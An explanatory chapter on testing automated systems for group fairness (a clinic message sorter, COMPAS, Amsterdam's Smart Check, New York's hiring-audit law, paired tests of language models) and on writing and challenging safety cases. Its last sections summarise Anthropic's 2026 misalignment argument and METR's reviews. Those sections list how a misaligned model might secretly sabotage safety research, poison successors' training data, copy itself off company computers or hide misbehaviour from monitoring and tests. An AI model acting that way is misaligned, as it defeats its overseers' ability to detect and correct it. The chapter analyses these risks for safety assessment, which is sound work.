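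The clinic's sorter reads one message and picks a pile, so it receives little information that could distinguish a test from real use. Real messages sent through the normal software look the same in a test as on a working day. Invented messages may look different, particularly if a tester writes them all in complete sentences and puts the symptom first.

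## Checking whether a system treats groups of people fairly

Even if the clinic's sorter catches all of the about 60 urgent second-language messages in its 299-message test, its true miss rate for those patients could be as high as 5 percent, five times the clinic's limit. A fairness check compares results like this across groups. The team chooses the groups, the harm and the measure, identifies who belongs to each group, runs the test, decides what to do about any gap, and repeats the check once the system is in use.

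### Choosing the groups

Starting from the harm helps narrow down which groups to check. At the clinic, the harm is a long wait for a seriously ill patient, so the relevant groups are patients whose urgent messages might look routine. The hazard log already lists second-language patients. The team might add elderly patients whose relatives write for them and people who dictate their messages because of a disability.

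A list of groups copied from a law may be incomplete. New York City's rules for hiring software require figures broken down by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that traced the omission partly to industry lobbying.

Groups also overlap. A sorter might work for elderly patients and for second-language patients but fail elderly second-language patients. The team can't test every combination, because each split leaves fewer cases in each group and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false result, as does each retest of a failed sorter. The team should name a few main groups before the test and treat any other gap as something to investigate.

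### Four measures of fairness

- **Selection-rate ratio:** the share of a group that the system selects, divided by the share it selects from the group it favours most. If a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under the *four-fifths rule*, US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a tool disadvantages a group, though this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test.
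- **Equal miss rates:** the miss rate is the same in each group.
- **Equal false-alarm rates:** the system wrongly flags the same share of the people who are not true cases.
- **Equal precision:** when the system flags someone, it is right equally often in each group.

Suppose the clinic's sorter flags 500 messages a week and, as in the earlier example, all five of its misses are from second-language patients.

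| | Second-language patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a week | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Urgent messages | 20 | 80 |
| Messages flagged | 100 | 400 |
| Urgent messages flagged | 15 | 80 |
| Share flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Precision | 15% | 20% |

The selection-rate ratio is a perfect 1 and the false-alarm rates are nearly equal, yet the sorter misses a quarter of urgent messages from second-language patients. The ratio depends only on how many messages the sorter flags in each group, not on whether those messages are urgent. A hiring tool that picked applicants at random would also have a ratio of about 1.

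### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Chouldechova then showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that a score with equal precision for both groups could not also have both equal miss rates and equal false-alarm rates, because the groups' reoffending rates in the data differed: 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

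The proof takes only a few steps. Call the share of true cases *p*. Out of *N* people, *pN* are true cases, and the system catches *pN* × (1 − miss rate) of them. If half its flags are right, it raises one false alarm for each case it catches. In general, it raises (1 − precision) ÷ precision false alarms per case caught. Dividing the false alarms by the number of people who are not cases, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives:

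false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

A system might have a precision of 50 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If the first group has 100 true cases, the system catches 80 and raises 80 false alarms among the other 900 people, a false alarm rate of 8.9 percent. If the second group has 200 true cases, the system catches 160 and raises 160 false alarms among the other 800, a rate of 20 percent. Someone in the second group who has done nothing wrong is more than twice as likely to be flagged, and no tuning can change that while precision and miss rate stay equal across the groups. All three measures can be equal only if the groups have the same share of true cases or the system makes no errors.

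A system can have equal error rates across groups if it applies a different cut-off to each, but this lowers its precision, the share of flagged people who are true cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which half of group A and 30 percent of group B are true cases. With the same cut-off for both, precision is 73 percent in A and 69 percent in B, while the false-alarm rates are 27 and 9 percent. Lowering B's cut-off raises its false-alarm rate to 27 percent and reduces its miss rate from 53 to 27 percent, both close to A's, but B's precision falls to about 54 percent. U.S. employers also can't lawfully use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in hiring.

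The clinic can ask for all the measures to be equal across groups at once because 1 percent of messages are urgent in both groups. If second-language patients wrote only when they felt quite ill, and 2 percent of their messages were urgent, the clinic would have to choose among the measures. A miss rate of 1 percent and a precision of 20 percent for everyone would then mean false-alarm rates of 4 percent for other patients and 8 percent for second-language patients.

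### Which measure should win

The argument for equal precision is that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone who is flagged. If it doesn't, an official who reads "high risk" should believe it less for some groups than for others. But equal precision doesn't protect people whom the system overlooks, and innocent members of one group can still face far more investigations than those of another.

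That second problem makes equal false-alarm rates attractive, but *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives two reasons why a low rate can mislead. Making predictions worse for a group can lower its false-alarm rate, in which case a court detains people by chance rather than because they are the riskiest. The rate also falls if more people who were never likely to reoffend enter the group, because the same number of wrongly detained people is divided by a larger total. Likewise, if second-language patients started sending more appointment requests that the sorter handled correctly, their false-alarm rate would fall without any improvement in the sorter.

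Miss rates have a similar weakness. If most of one group's urgent messages are easy to sort, its miss rate will look good even if the sorter handles that group's difficult messages badly. *p* can also be biased. COMPAS's figures count arrests, so they partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

The sensible choice of measure depends on which error hurts people. A false alarm at the clinic gives a patient a quick reply and takes a minute of a clinician's time, whereas a miss can injure someone, so the clinic should compare miss rates. In a welfare fraud model, a false alarm means an honest person is investigated, so the team should compare false alarm rates first. The team should also set a maximum error rate for each group. Without one, a sorter that missed a quarter of every group's urgent messages would count as fair.

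### Getting data about groups

To compare groups, the team has to know who is in them, but European law gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health. Some developers respond by collecting none of this data. The system can still be biased, because other information, such as a postcode, can stand in for ethnicity, and without group data the team has no way to check. It is better to keep group data out of the model and use it only for testing.

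The clinic could ask patients for their first language when they register, explain why, and store the answer where the sorter can't read it. Interpreters need the same information. The translation program's record of which messages it translated would be a poor substitute because it would miss patients who write in halting English.

An outside evaluator may not need access to personal records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists who could not lawfully see the city's records designed tests for the city to run on its own data. The city returned only totals for each group. This let them examine the system, but the process was slow and depended on trust, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

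Some people will decline to answer, and even a few missing answers can change the result. In the example where 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced, suppose another 25 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125 and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 25 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues use this range to show how little a ratio of 0.8 can prove, but they don't recommend either extreme as a best guess.

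### How many cases each group needs

Suppose the sorter misses 1 percent of other patients' urgent messages and 3 percent of second-language patients'. The clinic wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this large, and no more than a 5 percent chance of finding a gap where none exists. For miss rates *a* and *b*, the number of urgent messages needed from each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

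The 7.85 comes from the two chosen percentages. A slightly fuller version of the formula gives the figures in the table.

| Miss rates to tell apart | Urgent messages per group | Weeks of second-language traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 100 | 5 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 14 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 | 38 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 115 |

If the clinic waited 38 weeks for live messages, the sorter would miss about 23 urgent ones from second-language patients in that time. The team should therefore look for these cases in last year's archive, where about 1,040 urgent messages from second-language patients are scattered among 104,000. Clinicians would have to read about 77,000 to find 770, which would take 214 hours at ten seconds each. This is a lot of work, but the harm from one missed heart attack would justify far more.

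A small test is worse than none if people take "no significant difference" to mean that the system treats groups equally. With 60 messages from second-language patients, the team would probably get that result even if the sorter missed these patients' messages three times as often as other patients'. The team should instead set the largest gap in miss rates it will tolerate and release the sorter only if the data rule out a larger one.

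### Testing language models with matched pairs

Testers can also avoid collecting personal data by inventing the people. In a *paired test*, the system receives two versions of the same document that differ only in a clue to the person's group, such as a name. Economists have long sent employers paired job applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave similar pairs to 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* Each model played a hiring manager and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

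For race, each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates. Bias shows only in pairs where the two candidates got different answers. GPT-3.5, from 2023, said yes only to the candidate with a typically White name in 953 pairs and only to the one with a typically Black name in 443. The difference, 510, is 2.1 percent of all pairs. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points, though two of those results could be chance after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues point out that a reversed gap is still unequal treatment.

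Many systems write open-ended text, which is harder to count than a yes or no. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. They asked five models to estimate a salary, list ten suitable jobs and write a short recommendation. To compare two job lists, they divided the number of jobs on both lists by the number on at least one. To compare recommendations, they counted words about warmth and words about drive and competence.

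The models gave the male version a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 1.0 and 2.8 percent. They described the female version more warmly. But the résumés also contained different descriptions, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men, and the models largely echoed these. With identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. The researchers also repeated some prompts, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and this variation could be mistaken for bias.

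The two studies share only some of their models and signs of gender, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Together they suggest that a company shouldn't assume a model that shortlists women fairly will also recommend fair pay. Both studies used mostly small or older models, so neither shows how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Testers should therefore use the full prompt and real job descriptions.

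The clinic could make its own pairs by having bilingual staff rewrite urgent messages the way second-language patients write, keeping the symptoms the same. In the best case, where the sorter never misses an original whose rewritten version it catches, about 400 pairs would be enough to detect the gap between 1 and 3 percent. However, staff may write more clearly than a frightened patient, so the pairs can't replace real messages. If the clinic later has a model draft replies, checking whether each reply tells the patient when to seek emergency care would be more useful than counting warm words. Clinicians can do this check without knowing which version of the message each reply answers.

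### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what researchers recommend and still abandoned Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019 to take over this job from caseworkers. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the real errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

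Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model.

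| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants merited investigation, so some conflict between the rows was inevitable.

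The city chose the measure in the second row, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the measure understated the problem for honest applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged when counting everyone in the group, but 70 percent more likely when counting only those who had done nothing to merit investigation. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

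Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers as well. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, developers reweighted the training examples. Among applications that merited investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other applications. The gap by nationality almost vanished, but the difference in precision widened. The gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city hadn't checked, also widened.

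In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding real problems. Investigations probably increased because the cut-off was too low, since more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people.

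Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Chance could explain some of the reversal. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, a gap of 22 percent would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

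An advisory council that included welfare recipients had asked the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that using a model to screen every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Better statistics couldn't have resolved that objection, because it concerned whether to build the system at all.

The city's decision to stop using Smart Check was reasonable, since the model failed at its main task as well as on fairness. But the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups "more equally" than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

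### New York City's Local Law 144

Amsterdam chose to test its model, but New York City has required such tests by law since July 2023. The law, Local Law 144, covers software that replaces or substantially assists an employer's judgement about candidates. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city department that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may not use such a tool without a bias audit from the past year. An independent auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, race and the two combined, and the employer publishes a summary. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

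Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen appeared in the first six months. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 by November 2024, from 31 organisations, including about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

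In 53 percent of the published audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. But the audits were often weak. In 83 percent, some applicants' race or sex was missing. If these applicants all belonged to whichever group was being checked, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent if they resembled the other applicants. Some auditors used invented test data, including randomly generated scores, which can't be used to assess the tool. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

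The state's auditors then examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The State Comptroller's report, published in December 2025 and summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), called the enforcement "ineffective". City staff had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to its helpline never reached the right department.

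The department agreed to most of the recommendations, and it can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. It now has a new commissioner, more money and a data analysis division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits would still measure whom a tool selects, not whether it overlooks good candidates from some groups.

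### Deciding what to do about a gap

The clinic should set two criteria before it tests. The miss rate in each group must be within the 1 percent limit, and the data must rule out a gap between groups larger than the clinic will accept. If the sorter fails, the team should look for the cause before retraining anything, because a translation program that drops symptoms needs a different remedy from a model that was trained on too few examples of halting English.

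The clinic could also lower the cut-off for second-language messages, so that the sorter flags more of them. This treats the groups differently, but it gives the disadvantaged patients faster replies and does little harm to other patients, as long as clinicians can keep up with the urgent messages. The clinic should still take legal advice, because language is often a sign of ethnicity.

The simplest safeguard is for someone to read all the second-language messages in the routine pile. Reading about 1,900 messages a week would take roughly 45 minutes a day at ten seconds each. The reader needs to see the original text and know the language, so the clinic may have to share the work among several people. Their corrections would also show how many urgent messages the sorter misses, and the clinic could stop the extra reading once it had enough data to show that the gap was small.

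### Repeating the check after release

Smart Check passed its fairness test on old applications but failed on new ones, so a system that passes before release may still treat groups unfairly in use. A new version of the model can also change the result. Across three generations of OpenAI models, Gao and colleagues found a gap that favoured White names, then one that favoured Black names, then no clear gap. The clinic should keep its paired messages and run them on every new version before patients depend on it.

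A repeat test also needs new data, because old data can't show whether the applicants or the employer's use of the tool have changed. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports in New York for 2023. Only 13 were followed by another report in 2024, and some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones.

Alongside its general monitoring, the clinic needs separate figures for second-language patients. It can't rely on complaints for these, since people who struggle to write a message may also struggle to write a complaint. Counting misses is slow when only 20 urgent messages arrive each week, but the share of messages flagged can give an earlier warning. The sorter normally flags about 100 of these patients' 2,000 messages. A drop to 80 in one week is about twice the usual random variation. If the share for other patients hasn't also fallen, staff should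 reread that week's routine messages from second-language patients without waiting for the three days to pass.

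## Writing the safety case and having it challenged

By the release gate, the clinic's team has a hazard log, test results and separate figures for second-language patients. The head of the clinics still has to judge whether this evidence shows that the system is safe. In the safety case, the team states what it claims about safety and for which use, and argues that the evidence is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until its developer argues convincingly otherwise. The team therefore writes the case, and other people look for reasons to reject it.

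### The parts of a case

The *top claim* is the statement the team wants reviewers to accept, and the *context* gives the conditions under which it should hold. *Sub-claims* are smaller statements that together should imply the top claim. Each needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is good enough. *Assumptions* are statements the team relies on but hasn't proved.

Suppose the head of the clinics will tolerate up to 35 urgent messages a year waiting longer than 24 hours. A short case for the sorter could look like this.

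| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | No more than 35 urgent messages a year wait longer than 24 hours | Sub-claims A to D |
| Context | 10,000 messages a week, 100 of them urgent; the current versions of the sorter and the translation program | Clinic records |
| Sub-claim A | The sorter misses at most 1% of urgent messages, or 52 a year | No misses in 299 urgent messages drawn at random |
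| Sub-claim B | It misses at most 1% of urgent messages from second-language patients | No misses in 299 of their urgent messages |
| Sub-claim C | The nurse's evening check catches 40% of the misses | The nurse found 40 of 100 old messages hidden in the pile |
| Sub-claim D | Clinicians read the whole urgent pile within 24 hours | Reading times from a four-week trial in June |
| Assumption | Patients will write much as they did last year | None |

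If the sorter misses 52 messages and the nurse catches 40 percent of them, about 31 remain, which is within the limit.

### Attacking the clinic's case

Safety engineers call a doubt that would break an argument a *defeater*. A reviewer of this case could first question the nurse's catch rate. The nurse found 40 of the 100 messages hidden in the pile, but the true rate could easily be 30 percent, which would leave 36 messages a year. A bigger problem is that the current sorter missed nothing in its tests, so the team had to hide messages that an earlier version had missed. The current version may make different mistakes, including confident ones that never reach the nurse's list. If the nurse catches only 20 percent, about 42 messages a year would remain.

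The reviewer could also accept every sub-claim and still reject the top claim. None of the sub-claims covers the messaging software, which has to carry the urgent mark to the inbox. If it loses one mark in a hundred, about 51 more urgent messages a year end up in the routine pile. The nurse's list leaves them out because the sorter labelled them urgent. The hazard log has an entry for lost marks, but the team forgot to add it to the argument.

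The season also matters. Clinicians kept up with the urgent messages in June, but in January they may have twice as many messages and several colleagues off sick.

Even a case without such gaps is less certain than each of its sub-claims. If the team is 95 percent sure of each of the four sub-claims, and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only about 81 percent sure that all four are true.

The team can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the system or a more modest claim. To answer the one about lost marks, it can cite tests of the program that compares the sorter's records with the pile. It can't measure how well the nurse catches the current sorter's mistakes until the sorter has made some, so for now it should leave the nurse out of the calculation and claim only that at most 52 messages a year will be delayed. That exceeds the limit, so the head of the clinics has to accept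 a higher risk or ask for another safeguard.

### Oil platforms, railways and the Nimrod

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In many other industries, safety meant following design rules, and a company that had followed them had little reason to ask what else could go wrong. Accidents discredited this approach. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators argue for the safety of their own platforms, and Britain made this a legal duty in 1992. Railway companies had to write safety cases from 1994, and the Ministry of Defence came to require them for military equipment.

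One of the ministry's own safety cases became the standard example of a bad one. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented the deaths. The people responsible had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly.

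Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger rather than reassurance. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered and rejected the idea. A new name would probably have done little for the Nimrod, which needed an adviser who read the documents and objected.

### Should developers of general-purpose AI write them?

In an early and influential proposal, Buhl and colleagues argued that frontier AI developers should write safety cases. A developer's safety framework applies to all its models, while a safety case would cover just one. The safety case would also have to justify the framework by explaining why a model below the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough to release. The developer would write the case, an independent party would review it, and the board or a regulator would decide whether the model could be released.

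For current models, Buhl and colleagues sketch an *inability argument*, which is that the model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries, because it lacks the necessary capabilities. Their example of an unacceptable risk is a yearly chance of one in ten million or more that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Nobody can test for that directly, because by the 3/*n* rule that the clinic uses, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event. The developer has to rely instead on capability tests, expert opinions and red-teaming, and a reader has to trust the judgement that connects this evidence to the number. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as an illustration, not as an adequate case.

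Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, object that proposals for AI use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write about release, when a developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. They also criticise a published template that goes straight from the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks to test results, without explaining why those tests are enough.

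The criticism is mostly right, though Buhl and colleagues mention cases that begin before development. A developer that waits until release to write its case has a finished product to defend, as does a team that fills in its intake form late. A fuller case would include evidence from development, such as Moonshot's comparison of its model with and without hacking material. But engineers understand why a thicker turbine blade survives a bird strike much better than anyone understands why a training method makes a model honest. AI developers will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model than engine makers rely on tests of the finished engine.

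Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He argues that writing safety cases is bad for developers' thinking, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", a document produced to rubber-stamp a decision. But BAE Systems had the proper method available and still produced paper safety, so developers can't dismiss the objection by promising to write safety cases properly; they need critics from outside the team.

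A case also goes out of date. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of better tools and prompting, and for further training that uses up to a tenth of the original computing power. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer must write a new case. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed software that links claims to continuing measurements, so that a bad reading prompts staff to revise the argument. The clinic could do this with a spreadsheet that links sub-claim B to the share of second-language messages flagged each week.

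### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed safety arguments from a frontier laboratory. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, Model 2. One part concerns *misalignment*, which roughly means that a model's internal reasoning pursues something a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

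Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe. For instance, a model could secretly weaken safety research, poison its successors' training data, or copy itself to computers outside the company. Its main claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm is low.

As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the company divides naturally arising misalignment into three kinds and adds up their risks. Each risk is a product:

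risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The table shows how Anthropic's claims fit into this calculation.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful is it? | Would safeguards limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
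| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough routes to catastrophe, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low. Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", supports much of the rest. A model with such capabilities could plan and act against the company without leaving signs that monitoring would detect.

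Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make widespread hidden misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately harmful training and its review of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, these could reasonably add up to "very unlikely" if they are independent. But at least two could fail for the same reason, because a model that could hide its misbehaviour might have passed the alignment tests, and earlier models might have hidden theirs too. The argument from earlier models also resembles BAE Systems' argument from the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, although Anthropic, unlike BAE Systems, doesn't rely on the record alone.

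Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of widespread hidden misalignment is one in a thousand if Claim 1 is true and one in twenty if it is false. If Claim 1 has a 10 percent chance of being false, the overall chance is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

That is about six times the figure for someone who assumes Claim 1 is true, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. It is the same problem as a message that fools both the sorter and the nurse.

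Anthropic accepts that if Claim 1 failed, many of its other claims would too. It lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers make them larger. Some misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be more harmful and harder to find than the company expects.

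Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating but not with all of the argument for it. He rejects Claim 6 because safeguards are unlikely to stop misalignment that nobody has detected. He also rejects Claim 7, for two reasons. The eight routes involve intentional sabotage, whereas he reads OpenAI's July incident as mostly incidental harm by a model pursuing something else. He also argues that a company prepared for eight named dangers shouldn't expect to do as well against one it hasn't imagined.

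His most damaging point is that Anthropic did not notice that its models might have had internet access in about 141,000 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted a search. As a result, Anthropic's description of its own test conditions was wrong for months. This matters because Claim 5 depends partly on the company noticing when a model misbehaves. However, the search was retrospective and the runs were tests, so monitoring of everyday internal use may be better.

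A safeguard described in a safety case can also be switched off in practice. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that filters against biological weapons had been off for a large set of conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Reviewers should ask for proof that each safeguard is switched on.

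### What METR accepted and disputed

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed two parts of the August report. On 20 October it published its review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the company's check. Reviewers who have only the report can test its logic, for example by asking which claims depend on Claim 1, but they can't search the transcripts for misbehaviour that the company missed.

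METR had much more information for its review of the section on automated research. The main question there was whether Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold, which can happen in two ways under the company's policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the first as a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which no model seems close to doing. The second is that the company sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without AI's help. For the second to apply, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

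In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but disputed the public account of the speed-up. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations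 leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. On the same day, the evaluators published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which most of the team judged that models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. By Brinsa's account, a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The part of the estimate based on benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on one assumption about how difficult the tasks were.

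A threshold therefore needs a rule about who has to prove what. Anthropic hadn't crossed it in August if critics must show that the company is above two, but it could hardly have avoided declaring the threshold met if the company must show that it is below two. Buhl and colleagues' starting assumption points to the second rule, which is stricter. That rule also makes more sense for a warning, because a false alarm leads to some extra precautions, while a late one may come after the danger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

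On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

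Outsiders cannot tell how much METR's review, which had appeared five days earlier, contributed, because Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and METR had been examining Anthropic's data since August.

Relying on forecasts is sensible here, because benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research that produced it. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had recognised a previous acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders have little way to check the forecast, because the company didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to become.

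### What makes a challenge useful

METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report shows why agreement with a conclusion can be misleading. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research with catastrophic results was very low. But it found the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by later evidence, such as its own tests of the model. If METR had reported only that it agreed, Anthropic would have been free to use the same weak survey for a stronger model.

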